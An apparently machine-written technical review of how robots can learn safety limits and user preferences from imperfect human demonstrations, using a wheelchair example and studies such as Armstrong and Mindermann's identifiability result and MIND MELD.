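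The data have to be correct as well as dense. SECURE assumes that every state in a task demonstration is safe, which is false if a novice's successful attempt includes a near miss. Even when Yang and colleagues trained their function on 1,600 correctly labelled states in a simple simulation with one obstacle, it classed 4.1% of unsafe states as safe. They say SECURE offers empirical assurance, not an absolute guarantee.

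The filter also needs an accurate model of the robot and the objects around it to predict where each action will lead. If the filter allows an approach at 3 centimetres a second but a worn joint moves the arm at 5, the proof no longer applies. Ahmed, Akash and Begum (2026), in *To Do or Not to Do*, argue that the small, noisy datasets available outside the laboratory are rarely enough to build such a model. They add that the limits depend on the setting, since a spilled drink is more dangerous in an older person's home than in a factory.

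A limit learned on one robot may also be wrong for another. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) shows that limits inferred from expert demonstrations describe the states from which that particular robot can no longer avoid failure, not the failures themselves. For example, an expert might brake a metre before a wall in a heavy wheelchair but only half a metre before it in a light one. The light chair would brake earlier than necessary if it used the heavy chair's limit, while the heavy chair would crash if the limits were swapped. Demonstrations on several different robots could help to distinguish the wall's position from each robot's braking distance, but this has not been tried yet.

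The hardest part of turning failures into safety limits is covering states that nobody tested. In *Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024), people taught a simulated drone to fly through a gate by correcting it when it seemed about to crash. The drone mostly approached too high, so most corrections came near the top edge. The learned limit was accurate there but had hardly changed from its starting point at the bottom edge. Novices' failures could leave similar gaps if everyone misses on the same side.

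Ahmed and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee. They use the demonstrations to find a region where the robot's camera can see the goal and the policy can recognise it, then steer the robot back whenever it is about to leave. Inside this region, the policy should succeed at its highest rate. In 50 trials on a real arm, the method raised one policy's success rate from 60% to 87%. It needs no model of the robot's dynamics, but it assumes that no new obstacle hides the goal, and it does not check whether the robot's elbow will hit a glass on the way.

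Prabhakar and Billard suggest using learned limits alongside conventional ones. A fixed limit on speed or force would still apply where the learned boundary was wrong. But each added limit makes it more likely that no permitted action remains, so the robot also needs a fallback. Stopping is usually safe for an arm above a table, but not for a wheelchair halfway across a road.

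## How can a robot tell a mistake from a preference?

A robot cannot tell a mistake from a preference just by watching someone, no matter how long. It also has to assume how the person makes mistakes, measure this on tasks with known answers, or ask about it. In a driving simulator, a car that measured each person's errors and corrected for them reached its goal about twice as often as one that treated the teaching as correct. But that method counts any departure from the "right" answer as an error, even a deliberate one.

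### A wheelchair and a table

Suppose a wheelchair user drives past the same table 20 times and leaves an average gap of 10 centimetres. They may like passing close because it saves time. Or they may want a gap of 30 centimetres but have a joystick that pulls the chair 20 centimetres towards the table. Automatic steering should keep the narrow gap in the first case and widen it in the second.

The recordings show only a total:

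average gap = preferred gap + consistent error + average random error

Over 20 passes, the random errors largely cancel out, but we still can't separate the other two terms, because 10 + 0 and 30 − 20 both equal 10. Another thousand passes would give us a more precise total but wouldn't tell us how to split it. The variation between passes doesn't help either, since a skilled driver and a driver with a constant pull can both be very steady.

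### Why behaviour alone cannot settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a much more general version of this problem. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Behaviour results from a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner", which turns that reward into actions. The planner includes all of the person's skills, habits and errors.
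2. An observer sees only the actions, so every combination of reward and planner that produces those actions fits the evidence equally well.
3. For any reward at all, some planner produces the observed actions. One such planner ignores the reward and always does what the person did.
4. Behaviour alone therefore rules out no reward.

A competent driver who wants to avoid the table makes the same movements as a driver who wants to hit it but always does the opposite of what would work. More data cannot help tell them apart, because even an observer who knew what the driver would do in every state could not determine which one it was.

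Preferring the simpler explanation does little to help the robot tell the perverse driver from the competent one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the reward and the planner. By this measure, the two explanations are about equally simple, since the program for the perverse driver only has to reverse the sign of the reward and then reverse it back inside the planner.

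Some absurd explanations are even simpler. Any explanation has to reproduce the behaviour, so its program cannot be much shorter than the shortest program for that behaviour. Two absurd explanations are barely longer than this minimum. One is that the person wants nothing and follows a fixed rule, and the other is that the person always wants to do exactly what they are doing. A realistic explanation also has to specify the size of each of the person's biases, which probably makes it longer.

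The claim about realistic explanations is a conjecture, and the proofs assume a "reasonable" programming language. But the problem of the perverse driver doesn't depend on the conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", their term for assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. People often agree about each other's mistakes, so they must share some of these assumptions. Meltzoff's toddlers, who completed acts that an adult had failed to complete, may have relied on them too.

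For a wheelchair, we can easily assume that people don't want to crash, which rules out a driver who crashes on purpose. Working out whether a driver prefers a gap of 10 centimetres or 30 requires a more specific assumption, because a sensible person who drives fairly well could prefer either.

### Four possible assumptions

Most of the methods for learning from imperfect demonstrations rely on one of four assumptions, and some novices break each of them.

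| Assumption | What the robot could infer | A novice who breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| People err at random around what they want | The average gap is the preferred one | Someone whose joystick pulls to one side |
| Most attempts are good | The usual gap is right and unusual ones are mistakes | One of several beginners who all misjudge the chair's width |
| Someone can label or rank the attempts | The gaps in the best-rated attempts are the preferred ones | Someone who doesn't notice how close they came |
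| The robot can learn a person's errors | The preferred gap is the observed one minus the usual error | Someone whose errors change from task to task or week to week |

The BED filter makes the second assumption and T-REX makes the third. The first is the most common in inverse reinforcement learning, usually in a form called Boltzmann rationality:

P(a | s) is proportional to exp(β · Q(s, a))

Here Q(s, a) is the value of an action to the person, and β measures how reliably they choose well. If a wide pass has a value of 2 and a close one a value of 1, a person with β = 1 passes wide 2.7 times as often as close. With β = 3, the ratio is 20. For any positive β, the person chooses the better action more often, so a robot that sees mostly close passes must infer that the person prefers them.

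The robot also has to know which options the person had. For example, the person may pass close to the table because a bag on the floor, outside the camera's view, blocks the wider route. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), earlier work found that mistakes about a person's options can be catastrophic.

### What a wrong assumption costs

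In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness and overconfidence in their control over chance events. They inferred each simulated person's reward under different assumptions. Treating a consistently biased person as randomly noisy was sometimes worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the initial guess. Assuming the right type of bias but the wrong amount still worked better than assuming random noise.

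A robot that correctly models a person's bias can sometimes learn more about their preferences than it could if they were rational. In one of Chan and colleagues' examples, a far-sighted driver merges in the same way whether or not they like speed. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake only if they like speed, so the robot can infer their preference.

According to *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), researchers can get a better model of human behaviour by adding detail by hand or by learning the model from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tested the second approach in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*. They simulated 12 kinds of demonstrator moving around small grids in which a few squares carried rewards or penalties. Six always took the action that seemed best to them, and the other six were randomly noisy versions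 of the first six.

A neural network learned how each kind of demonstrator turned rewards into actions. In one version, it first trained on 7,000 grids with known rewards. In another, it had no known rewards but started out as a model of a near-perfect planner. The table shows what percentage of the maximum reward a robot could collect by planning with the inferred reward.

| Method | Perfect demonstrator | Randomly noisy demonstrator | Average over all 12 |
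|---|---|---|---|
| Assume perfect choices | 87.3 | 8.5 | 67.0 |
| Assume random noise | 73.9 | 90.7 | 79.7 |
| Learn errors, some rewards known | 86.9 | 91.4 | 89.5 |
| Learn errors, starting near perfect | 88.5 | 91.3 | 86.4 |
| Learn errors with neither aid | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

The last row shows Armstrong and Mindermann's problem in practice. With neither aid, the network inferred an almost worthless reward, yet it predicted behaviour better than the other versions. It predicted 72% of the perfect demonstrator's actions in new grids, compared with 64% for the version that started near perfect. A model that predicts a wheelchair user's driving well may therefore still be wrong about what the user wants.

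Shah and colleagues were cautious about learning biases, because the network was an imperfect planner. An exact planner that assumed perfect choices recovered 98.1% of the reward when it learned from the perfect demonstrator, but only 8.7% from the noisy one and 71.9% on average. Its precision therefore helped only when the assumption was roughly right. The test was also fairly lenient, since a robot could score well by finding the best square and staying there, whereas a wheelchair has to get the gap right along the whole route.

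### Do small errors in the model matter?

No model of human error will be exactly right. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that with continuous actions, a tiny mismatch between the model and the person can cause a huge error in the inferred reward. However, in their proof, the person deviates from the model at exactly the recorded actions, which is unlikely to happen by accident.

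They also prove a more encouraging result:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2 / c) × average mismatch between model and person

The constant c is large when a small change in what people want clearly changes what they do. Halving the mismatch halves the limit on the error. The result assumes, roughly, that making an option more rewarding never makes a person less likely to choose it. Hong and colleagues found this assumption plausible for many biases but gave a simple navigation problem where it fails.

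The researchers tested the idea on ten volunteers playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players misjudged gravity and often crashed before moving far enough sideways. An algorithm tried to infer the pad's position from their flying. Its error fell steadily as the researchers shifted its model of the player from a near-perfect pilot towards the players' actual behaviour.

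That test had only one unknown number, the pad's position, and each better model included more of the players' recorded behaviour. Someone who improves a model by guesswork may not approach the truth so directly. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data would identify a single reward if the model were correct, but in the wheelchair example two preferences fit the same data.

Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic. Their analysis in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* suggests that very mild mistakes in the model can lead to very large errors in the reward. The two papers are consistent because the limit that Hong and colleagues prove holds only under certain conditions, but a robot cannot easily check whether a particular novice meets those conditions.

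### Learning to read behaviour from examples

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, train a network to predict the reward directly from behaviour, using many tasks with known rewards and no model of how people turn aims into actions. On the grids that Shah and colleagues used, the network recovered nearly all of the reward from every kind of demonstrator.

The method can cope with behaviour that is consistently wrong. In one set of simulated tasks, a robot arm circled a point away from its real goal. The network learned from 1,280 tasks how such movements relate to goals, and a new policy trained on its rewards covered 93% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 96% for a policy trained on the true reward. The network could also infer that an arm should pick up an object and carry it to a goal when the demonstrator had only reached towards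 the goal. Policies trained on those rewards covered 82% of the distance, compared with 90% with the true reward.

This works only if different aims produce different behaviour. If half of the drivers who pass a table at 10 centimetres want that gap and the other half want 30, the network will learn an average of the two groups' rewards, which may suit neither. The people in the training data also have to make the same kinds of mistakes as the user, and collecting enough of that data could be hard. The demonstrators in the experiments were all programs. With 80 circling tasks and 100 labelled states for each, the average distance covered fell from 93% to 50%.

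### MIND MELD

Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and colleagues (2022), in *MIND MELD*, learned from real people and adjusted for each person's errors. Their method extends DAgger, in which a teacher corrects the robot's own attempts. It works as follows:

1. People watch prerecorded drives in a simulator and turn a steering wheel to show how the car should have steered.
2. A route planner and a controller calculate the right steering angle at each moment.
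3. A network learns to predict the difference between the right angle and the person's angle. It uses the angles the person gave just before and after that moment, plus a few numbers that describe the person's style.
4. A new user completes the same drives. The network stays fixed, and the algorithm adjusts only the user's style numbers.
5. When the user teaches a new task, the robot adds the predicted difference to each angle they give and trains on the result.

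Suppose the correct steering angle is 90 degrees and someone who habitually understeers gives 60. If the network has learned their style, it adds about 30 degrees. Because it also uses the angles that follow, it can correct people who react late. An extra term in training pushes the network to encode how the person errs in the numbers that represent their style.

Seventy-six people supplied the training data for MIND MELD, and another 42 tested it. Each tester taught a simulated car to reach a ball without hitting obstacles, using MIND MELD, ordinary DAgger and behaviour cloning in random order. The car reached the ball 2.1 times as often with MIND MELD as with DAgger, and 2.6 times as often as with behaviour cloning. By the seventh round of teaching, the car trained with MIND MELD had reached the ball at least once for every tester, which neither of the other methods achieved.

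The style numbers were related to how much people oversteered or understeered and to how early or late they reacted. MIND MELD's advantage over DAgger was larger for people who reacted late, although lateness explained only about 13% of the variation. The testers trusted the MIND MELD car more than the DAgger car and found it less work to teach, even though both methods required the same kind of steering corrections.

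The corrections brought the testers' angles 37.6% closer to the right ones, but this figure comes from the calibration drives, which the algorithm also used to learn each tester's style. The results with the orange ball are stronger evidence, because that task was new.

However, MIND MELD does not separate mistakes from preferences. It treats the planner's route as correct, so if someone stays far from obstacles because they feel safer that way, the network will learn to remove that habit along with their late reactions.

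Calibration tasks for a wheelchair could avoid this by telling the user exactly what to aim for. Suppose the user has to follow a line of tape on the floor 50 centimetres from a wall but drives 30 centimetres from the wall on average, a drift of 20 centimetres towards it. If the same drift occurs beside the table, a gap of 10 centimetres means the user wanted 30. If they follow the tape accurately, passing close to the table is probably a choice.

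### Would the correction hold elsewhere and over time?

Schrum and colleagues chose a test task similar to the calibration drives, so their study does not show how well a correction transfers to a different kind of task. A joystick that pulls to the left probably does so everywhere, but a user who misjudges distances may do worse beside a low table than beside a wall. The participants were mostly students, with a mean age of about 22. The researchers had not yet tried a robot arm, which has more joints and a more complex interface, so they expected people to make different kinds of mistakes with it.

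They also assumed that each person's style stays constant, which is reasonable for a single session but not for months of use. Suppose practice reduces the wheelchair user's drift from 20 centimetres to 5. The user still wants a gap of 30 but now leaves 25. A robot that keeps adding 20 will estimate the preferred gap at 45, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected recording. The user would have to repeat the calibration from time to time.

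The robot might itself change how a person teaches. In *Reciprocal MIND MELD* (Schrum, Hedlund-Botti and Gombolay, 2023), the robot learns how a person's teaching falls short and tells them how to improve it. If the advice works, the correction the robot learned from their earlier teaching no longer fits their new demonstrations.

A robot can also learn from people's improvement, because people who get better at a task gradually reveal what they were aiming for. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study this mathematically in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. They first consider a person whose average shortfall from the best possible choice shrinks towards zero. An observer can learn that person's best action by copying their latest choice in each state, but in general cannot learn how the other actions compare. If the user settles on a gap of 30 centimetres, the robot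 learns to leave 30 but not whether 20 would be nearly as good or frightening, which it would need to know in a room too narrow for 30.

The observer can learn more if the person keeps making random errors in the Boltzmann pattern while their estimate of each action's value improves. How often they choose each action then shows how much they value it. If the person learns fast enough, quadrupling the data roughly halves the observer's average error. Both results assume that practice eventually removes consistent errors. A permanent tremor or a faulty joystick would break that assumption, and the robot would mistake the resulting errors for preferences.

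### Asking about safety preferences

Other users' average preferences are a poor guide to what a particular user wants. *Automatic estimation and evaluation of multi-objective human preferences for learning from demonstration*, an ELSP news release about a University of Massachusetts Lowell study of household tasks, reports that preferences for how a robot moves should be treated as highly individual.

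The robot can ask. With the method in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), it looks for features that the demonstrations left unclear, then asks the person to choose between movements that differ in those features. For the wheelchair, the robot could show one route that passes 10 centimetres from the table and another that passes 30 centimetres from it. If both take the same time, the answer does not depend on the user's steering or on how much they value speed.

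A user's answer is still behaviour that the robot has to interpret. A gap that looks wide on a screen may feel too small from the chair. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite evidence that the order of questions changes what people say about their own values. Letting the user ride both routes at low speed, with a conventional limit to prevent contact, would be a better test than showing them pictures.

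Until it has an answer, the robot has to choose a gap. Suppose an unwanted detour carries a penalty of 1 point, and copying a mistake carries an average penalty of 10 because it sometimes ends in a collision. If p is the probability that the close pass was deliberate, the expected penalty is p for widening the gap and 10 × (1 − p) for copying it. Widening is better unless p is above 10/11, or about 91%. But a robot that always followed this rule would keep overruling users who like to pass close, because it would rarely become that certain from watching them drive.
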